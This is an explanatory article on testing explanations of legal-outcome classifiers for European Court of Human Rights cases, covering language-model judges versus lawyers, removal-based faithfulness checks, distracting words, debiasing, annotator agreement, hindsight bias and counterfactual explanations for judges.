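Legal experts can differ widely even when the text is readable. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that three examiners scored 1, 7 and 8 points. The answer reached the right conclusion but didn't name the decisive section of the law. The first examiner marked it down for this, while the second accepted that the reasoning implied the section. If Expert B was as strict as the first examiner, another lawyer might have passed several of the documents that B rejected.

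### Replacing the lawyer with a language model

Since lawyers are expensive, Namazov and colleagues tested whether language models could replace Expert B. They used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 2 with 27 billion, three open models that are now old. They gave each model the Convention article and a set of passages, and had it answer one of B's two questions and explain its answer. In some runs, they first gave it B's answers for the other four cases under the same article.

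The best agreement with Expert B was a Cohen's kappa of 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.71. In an earlier round with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the best was 0.29. The intervals for both figures are so wide that the larger models may not have been any better.

Even a kappa of 0.40 could come from formatting rather than legal judgement. A judge that looked only at formatting, accepting everything from Expert A and rejecting everything from MaRC and ISR, would reach a kappa of at least 0.73 if Expert B accepted all ten of A's selections, and at least 0.40 if B accepted only six. A fair test of a model judge should therefore give all the passages the same formatting and report agreement separately for each source.

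The models sometimes agreed with each other far more than with the lawyer. Mixtral and Gemma reached a kappa of 0.87 when judging sufficiency in one of the settings with examples. A majority vote among such models would add little, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On support, however, Mixtral's agreement with Llama was close to chance in every setting.

Expert B saw random words in the *Malayevy* passages, but the small Mistral model in the earlier round read them as a coherent story. It answered that they supported a violation because the family had received no adequate reasons for their eviction. The three larger models all rejected the passages, as Expert B had, but not always for the same reason. When given no examples, Gemma described a property dispute that did not interfere with private or family life. It had apparently made sense of the fragments and rejected them for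 their content.

More recent tests have language models grade written legal reasoning, which is easier to read than extracted passages. *AppellateGen* (2026) compared a model judge with four legal experts on 50 generated appeal judgments. Agreement on whether the appeal changed the original decision had a kappa of 0.452, which the paper calls substantial, although that value is usually labelled moderate. The rank correlation with the experts was 0.770 for consistency of the verdict but only 0.453 for consistency of the facts, which matter most when judging highlighted passages.

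*BenGER* (2026) reports a similar comparison for solutions to German legal problems. On average, the model judge's marks were within 0.01 points of the human mean, while the human reviewers' marks for the same solution typically spanned 23.9 points. But GPT-5.4-mini passed a test of whether it could replace a reviewer only on solutions written by people. Its correlation with the expert marks for a correct result was 0.76 on those solutions and 0.62 on solutions written by language models. The study had too few reviewers to be conclusive, but the weaker result matters for evaluating explanations, because the judge has to assess text selected or written by a machine.

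Using a model as the judge can also hide disagreement between lawyers. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave the disputed Thai exam answer 5.5, 6 and 5.5 points, close to the human average of 5.3 but far from the strictest examiner's mark of 1. A tester who saw only the models' marks would not learn that the examiners disagreed about the missing section.

A lawyer judging an explanation could answer a list of specific questions instead of a general one about sufficiency. Lee, On and colleagues (2026) turn court judgments into trees that contain the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion on each issue. They use the trees to check which issues a model's reasoning covers and whether it resolves them correctly. A similar list for the detention case could ask whether the highlighted passages give the length of the detention, show that no judge reviewed it, and mention any reason for the delay.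 Two lawyers would probably agree on those answers more often than on whether the passages are sufficient. A fragment that breaks off before the decisive words would also fail for a reason that anyone could check.

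## Finding out why a score and a lawyer disagree

Suppose an explanation of the detention case highlights the sentence that names the town of Dorva. Deleting this sentence lowers the classifier's confidence in a violation from 0.90 to 0.55, but a lawyer objects that the town has no bearing on the case. Or suppose the explanation highlights sentences A and B and the lawyer is satisfied, but deleting both lowers the confidence only to 0.88.

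Disagreements like these have four possible causes, and each needs a different response. If the score is an artefact of the edit, the tester has to redo the test. If the explanation misreports the model, the tester needs a better explanation method. If the model relies on legally irrelevant text and the explanation reports this correctly, the model needs fixing. If the lawyer applies a different standard from the tester's, or one that other lawyers dispute, the tester has to ask a different question or ask more lawyers. Checking the edit first makes sense because the checks on the explanation and the model also use removal scores.

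Before any of this, the tester should extend fragments to full sentences and score them again. Such fragments put off the lawyer in the experiment by Namazov and colleagues.

### Is the score an artefact?

To check the Dorva score, the tester deletes fifty other sentences of similar length, one at a time, and then removes the Dorva sentence in other ways, such as masking. If deleting the other sentences lowers confidence by 0.03 on average, and every method of removing the Dorva sentence lowers it by about 0.35, the score is probably sound. If deleting the other sentences lowers confidence by 0.30 each, or the drop for the Dorva sentence appears with only one method, the classifier is probably reacting to damaged text.

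Because "Dorva" is a name, the tester can run a cleaner check by leaving the sentence in place and substituting another town's name. The text then has no gap and still reads naturally. If confidence falls to about 0.60 anyway, missing text can't be the reason.

An artefact can also hide a real effect, which might explain why deleting A and B did nothing. The tester should check that A and B are in the part of the text the classifier receives, that no other sentence repeats them, and that the classifier's confidence on a blank text is well below 0.88.

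### Does the explanation misreport the model?

If A and B pass those checks and deleting them still has no effect, the tester deletes the other sentences, singly and in groups, to find text that does affect the result. If, for example, deleting the Dorva sentence lowers confidence to 0.55, the explanation left out the text that mattered most. Before rejecting A and B altogether, the tester should also delete them from the version without the Dorva sentence, in case the classifier relies on them only when the name is missing.

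An explanation with a high score can also be wrong about the model. Suppose a language model gives the reason "He had no hearing", and deleting A from a version of the case without B lowers its confidence from 0.88 to 0.55. The tester then changes A to "The authorities held him for 14 months, with a hearing every month." If confidence returns to 0.88, the reason identified the right sentence, but the model doesn't depend on the lack of a hearing. It may be responding to the 14 months, or just to the word "hearing".

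### Does the model rely on irrelevant text?

The tester replaces the highlighted text with a legally equivalent alternative and asks a lawyer whether a court could rely on the difference. Changing the town's name lowers the classifier's confidence from 0.90 to 0.60, but no court could give the name as a reason for its decision. The explanation is therefore right that the classifier relies on the name, and the lawyer has found a fault in the classifier.

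To run this check, you first need to know which words may be distracting the classifier. In 2022, Santosh and colleagues developed a way to find such words across a whole dataset of European Court of Human Rights cases. They repeatedly retrained decision trees, removing words as they went, and kept a list of the removed words. After they filtered out rare words, an expert on the Court sorted the rest into legally relevant and distracting ones, which took the expert much less time than marking up cases.

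The distracting words for predicting whether the Court found any violation included "represented", "national", "lawyer" and "summarised". The researchers also identified two distractors that aren't words, the state the complaint was against and the length of the text. Cases with a violation averaged 55 sentences, and those without one averaged 35.

Paragraph numbers were another distractor. The facts of inadmissible cases start at a lower paragraph number because no separate section on procedure comes before them. Removing the numbers from the test cases lowered the F1 of a classifier trained with them from 81.2 to 51.2. A classifier trained without the numbers scored 82.7, so the first classifier had relied heavily on them even though they weren't necessary for a similar score.

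The expert counted a word as relevant if it could enter into legal reasoning by itself, which is a debatable criterion. "Religious" failed because it doesn't state what a legal rule requires. "Detained", "arrested" and "hearing" also failed for the task of predicting which articles the Court found violated. In the detention case, those words describe the subject of the complaint. They don't settle the outcome, but a classifier that can't detect them may miss facts that do.

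### Training a model to ignore distractors

Santosh and colleagues removed the paragraph numbers from the data and used adversarial training for the other distractors. The classifier first turns the text into an internal representation, a list of numbers from which it predicts the outcome. The researchers added detectors that try to work out from the same numbers which state is involved, how long the text is and which distracting words it contains. Each detector learns to get better at this, while the part that produces the representation learns to minimise

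outcome loss − Σ λₖ × (loss of detector k),

where a loss measures how wrong a prediction is and λₖ sets the weight given to detector k. The minus sign rewards representations that help to predict the outcome but make the detectors fail.

Integrated Gradients gave every paragraph a score. If an expert had marked eight paragraphs in a case, agreement with that expert was the percentage of the model's eight highest-scoring paragraphs that the expert had also marked.

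| Prediction task | Random choice | Original model | No paragraph numbers | All distractors suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 28.2 | 29.7 | 31.5 | 34.5 |
| Articles invoked by the applicant | 36.7 | 39.1 | 41.5 | 44.8 |
| Articles violated | 36.7 | 40.1 | 41.9 | 46.0 |
| Articles violated, given those invoked | 36.7 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 44.9 |

Agreement rose by about 4 to 6 points in total, with little change in how well the models predicted outcomes. The original models barely beat random choice, so the lead over random choice roughly doubled in the last task and grew more in the others. Even so, more than half of the paragraphs the final models ranked highest were ones the expert hadn't marked. The difference between the last two columns was statistically significant in three of the four tasks.

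The expert who sorted the words also marked the cases for the first task, so the model could have moved closer to one person's view of the law. This is less of a worry because agreement also rose on the other three tasks, which used marks from an earlier project. But the researchers used an attribution method to measure agreement and did not delete the paragraphs, so the table doesn't show that the final models depend more on the marked text. They also suspect the models shifted partly to other distractors that their method missed.

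### Does removing bias change the explanations?

Someone who retrains the classifier to ignore Dorva needs to know whether its explanations are still faithful. El Kacemi and colleagues investigated a related question, using LegalBERT classifiers that assign Strasbourg cases to ten Convention articles. Their debiasing method comes from a theory in psychology that stereotypes vary along two dimensions, warmth and competence. They chose 38 pairs of opposite words on these dimensions and added a penalty to the training for each pair that occurred:

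penalty = max(0, c + 0.5),

where c measures how similar the model's representations of the two words are, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical in direction. The penalty pushes the two words apart until c reaches −0.5.

The researchers trained the ordinary and debiased versions five times each, from different random starting points. To measure bias, they compared how often the models predicted an article in cases with and without words for a gender or an ethnic minority. To test the explanations, they used SHAP to rank the words in 200 cases, then kept only the top few per cent and masked the rest. The table uses the form of sufficiency in which lower is better.

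| Average over five runs | Ordinary | Debiased |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.670 | 0.656 |
| Gap between gender groups | 0.149 | 0.156 |
| Gap between ethnic groups | 0.119 | 0.117 |
| Sufficiency, top 1% kept | 0.129 | 0.160 |
| Sufficiency, top 5% kept | 0.128 | 0.170 |
| Sufficiency, top 10% kept | 0.128 | 0.180 |

The debiasing didn't reduce bias, and the small change in F1 was within the variation between runs. Sufficiency got worse in all five runs, while comprehensiveness hardly changed. Pairing the same words at random made sufficiency worse by a similar amount, from 0.123 to 0.162 with the top 5% kept. The penalty itself therefore caused the decline, rather than anything specific to stereotypes.

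El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can't judge a model's fairness by the quality of its explanations. An auditor who saw only the explanation scores would have noticed a clear change and might have wrongly inferred that the model's bias had changed too. This result differs from that of Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2024), who tried five fairness methods on Strasbourg cases and found almost no effect on sufficiency.

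It is less certain that the explanations became less faithful. The researchers warn that heavy masking could have produced part of the effect, and their figures support this. If the top words contained the reasons for a prediction, keeping ten times as many should bring the score closer to zero. For the ordinary model it stayed at about 0.13, and for the debiased model it got worse. Both models may have been reacting mainly to the masking, which covered at least 90% of the text. Comparing these scores with those for a fully masked text would help show whether they were.

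Since the debiasing failed, the study also can't show how successful debiasing would affect explanations. For the detention case, the safest course after retraining is to repeat both tests by changing the town's name to see whether the classifier still relies on it and scoring the new explanations against random deletions.

### Would another lawyer object?

If the score is sound, the explanation is accurate and the highlighted text is legally relevant, the remaining possible cause of the disagreement is the standard the lawyer applied. A second lawyer who doesn't know the first one's assessment can test this by reviewing the same passages.

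*From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu et al., 2023) measured how much two specialists in human rights law agreed. The specialists read the facts of 40 Strasbourg cases, predicted the outcome for each article the applicant had invoked, and highlighted the text that supported their prediction. This produced 76 pairs of a case and an article. The kappa for agreement on the highlighted words averaged only 0.24 and exceeded 0.4 in 13 pairs. One specialist highlighted an average of 485 words per pair and the other 373.

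The same study, again using Integrated Gradients, compared six BERT-type classifiers with the specialists and found kappas of 0.09 to 0.12. The models agreed with each specialist about half as well as the specialists agreed with each other. They would look much worse if measured against perfect agreement. A tester should likewise judge an explanation's agreement with a lawyer against the agreement between two lawyers.

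Xu and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to vague instructions. Article 6, for example, covers several rights, but the specialists were told only that the applicant had invoked Article 6. They also agreed less on complaints that the Court's database had left out, which tended to be secondary. In these two groups, average kappa was 0.09 and 0.15, compared with 0.26 to 0.28 for the remaining pairs. Agreement was also lower for cases with more paragraphs.

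*Through the Lens of Split Vote* treats split votes among Strasbourg judges as a natural record of legal disagreement. The two specialists nevertheless agreed more on cases with split votes (0.34) than on unanimous ones (0.22). Xu and colleagues suggest that later judgments may have settled the questions that once divided the judges.

They also report that the specialists agreed more when they predicted different outcomes, perhaps because they picked the same facts but weighed them differently. This may be a mistake. In their description of the data, a value of 1 means the predictions were the same, and the higher agreement is the one reported for that value.

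In the detention case, the second lawyer might accept A and B while the first insists on including the prosecutor's requests for more time. A may be enough if the complaint is that no judge reviewed the detention, but the reasons for the delay also matter if the complaint is that the detention lasted too long. The tester should state the exact complaint and ask both lawyers again. If they still disagree, the first lawyer's objection is weak evidence against the explanation.

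How a tester reports agreement also matters. Raina and colleagues had three law students rate GPT-5.4's reasoning from 1 to 5. On how thoroughly the model had covered each step of the legal test, their ratings were within a point of each other 87% of the time, but the chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09. Either figure alone would be misleading because nearly all the ratings were 4 or 5, so ratings given at random in the same proportions would also have been close.

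### What the lawyer knew about the outcome

Two lawyers may also disagree because only one of them knows how the case ended. The lawyer who marked the facts for Namazov and colleagues knew that the Court had found a violation. The students in the study by Raina and colleagues could read the Court's reasoning. The expert who worked with Santosh and colleagues already knew many of the decisions.

Experiments suggest that knowing the outcome affects judgments of negligence. A 2016 article by Oeberst and Goeckenjan, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, found that hindsight biased judges' assessments of negligence. In ten experiments with 2,043 participants, *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* (2023) found that people who knew that harm had occurred thought it had been more probable, and therefore judged the person responsible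 to be more negligent.

Neither study asked anyone to mark facts, but a similar effect could occur when lawyers do. A lawyer who knows that the man from Dorva won will look for facts that support finding a violation, and may skip the sentence in which the man's own lawyer agreed to both extensions. A lawyer who doesn't know the outcome might mark that sentence as the state's best argument. Xu and colleagues also warn that annotators who disagree with an outcome may give biased reasons when they have to support it, so they had their specialists predict each outcome themselves.

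The tester can check for hindsight by having a lawyer mark the facts before learning the outcome and again afterwards. If the explanation matches the first set of marks but not the second, the disagreement comes from hindsight. The lawyer also shouldn't see the classifier's prediction, which could have the same effect as knowing the outcome.

### Judges and facts that never happened

Lawyers may also reject an explanation because of its form. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the prediction, such as "If a judge had reviewed the detention every month, the model would have predicted no violation." Yacoby, Green and colleagues showed such explanations to eight sitting judges in two US states (*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, 2022).

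The judges already used the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Local rules turn the scores into a recommendation, from unconditional release to detention. The researchers created realistic defendant profiles from an Iowa county's records. For each profile, the judges first saw the charge, the criminal history and the recommendation, and made a decision while thinking aloud. They then saw a list of single changes that would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient, such as one fewer missed court date, and could revise their decision.

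At first, the judges mistook the changes for new facts about the defendant. Some were confused because the defendant's record seemed to have become both better and worse. When the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges generally ignored them, because they had to decide about the actual defendant. The researchers gave the last four judges more training, and nearly all of them could then explain what a counterfactual was, but they still didn't use the counterfactuals in their decisions.

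One judge did see a use for them. If changing a single fact moved the recommendation by several steps, this judge would question the tool and might ask about that fact in court.

Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training explains the response. Judges often ask whether a harm would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but they don't ask what they would decide if the defendant had a different past. The study was small, tried only one way of presenting the changes and used a points system rather than a text classifier, so other designs might work better.

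For the detention case, this suggests presenting a counterfactual as a statement about the model and keeping it apart from the facts. A lawyer who mistakes "If a judge had reviewed the detention every month" for part of the file could misjudge the case. Lawyers may also find a change to what the authorities did easier to accept than a change to where the man lived, because the former resembles the "but for" question they already use, though the study didn't test this.

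A lawyer's refusal to use such a statement isn't evidence that the statement is false. The tester can check it by making the edit and running the model. If the prediction changes as stated, the explanation is accurate but didn't help this lawyer.

### Does the lawyer's objection count?

Suppose two lawyers who don't know the outcome reject the explanation that highlights Dorva, but every check confirms that the classifier relies on the name. People disagree about whether the lawyers' rejection counts against the explanation.

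A lawyer's objection to an explanation matters if the explanation is meant to justify a decision. Namazov and colleagues argue that decisions must be properly justified, so a system whose conclusions lack genuine legal grounds is problematic in practice. Raina and colleagues rank sound legal reasoning above accurate prediction because it makes courts legitimate in a democracy. They judge only a model's disclosed reasons and leave aside its hidden reasoning, which they compare to a court's private deliberations. On this view, "The man lived in Dorva" is a bad explanation even if it is perfectly faithful, because nobody could defend a judgment with it.

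If the purpose is to audit the model, the same explanation succeeds because it exposes the fault. Replacing it with one that highlights A and B would hide the fault, and a developer who chose explanation methods by lawyers' approval would tend to select the ones that hide such faults best. Raina and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that a fluent assessment may give reasons that didn't produce the decision.

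In this case, the lawyer's objection shows that the classifier is faulty, as the audit view holds. But an explanation doesn't justify a decision if it accurately reports a bad reason, or if it gives a good reason that played no part in the decision. An explanation used as a justification therefore has to pass both the removal test and the lawyer's review. For an audit, the removal test is enough, provided that the lawyer can understand the explanation well enough to recognise the fault.
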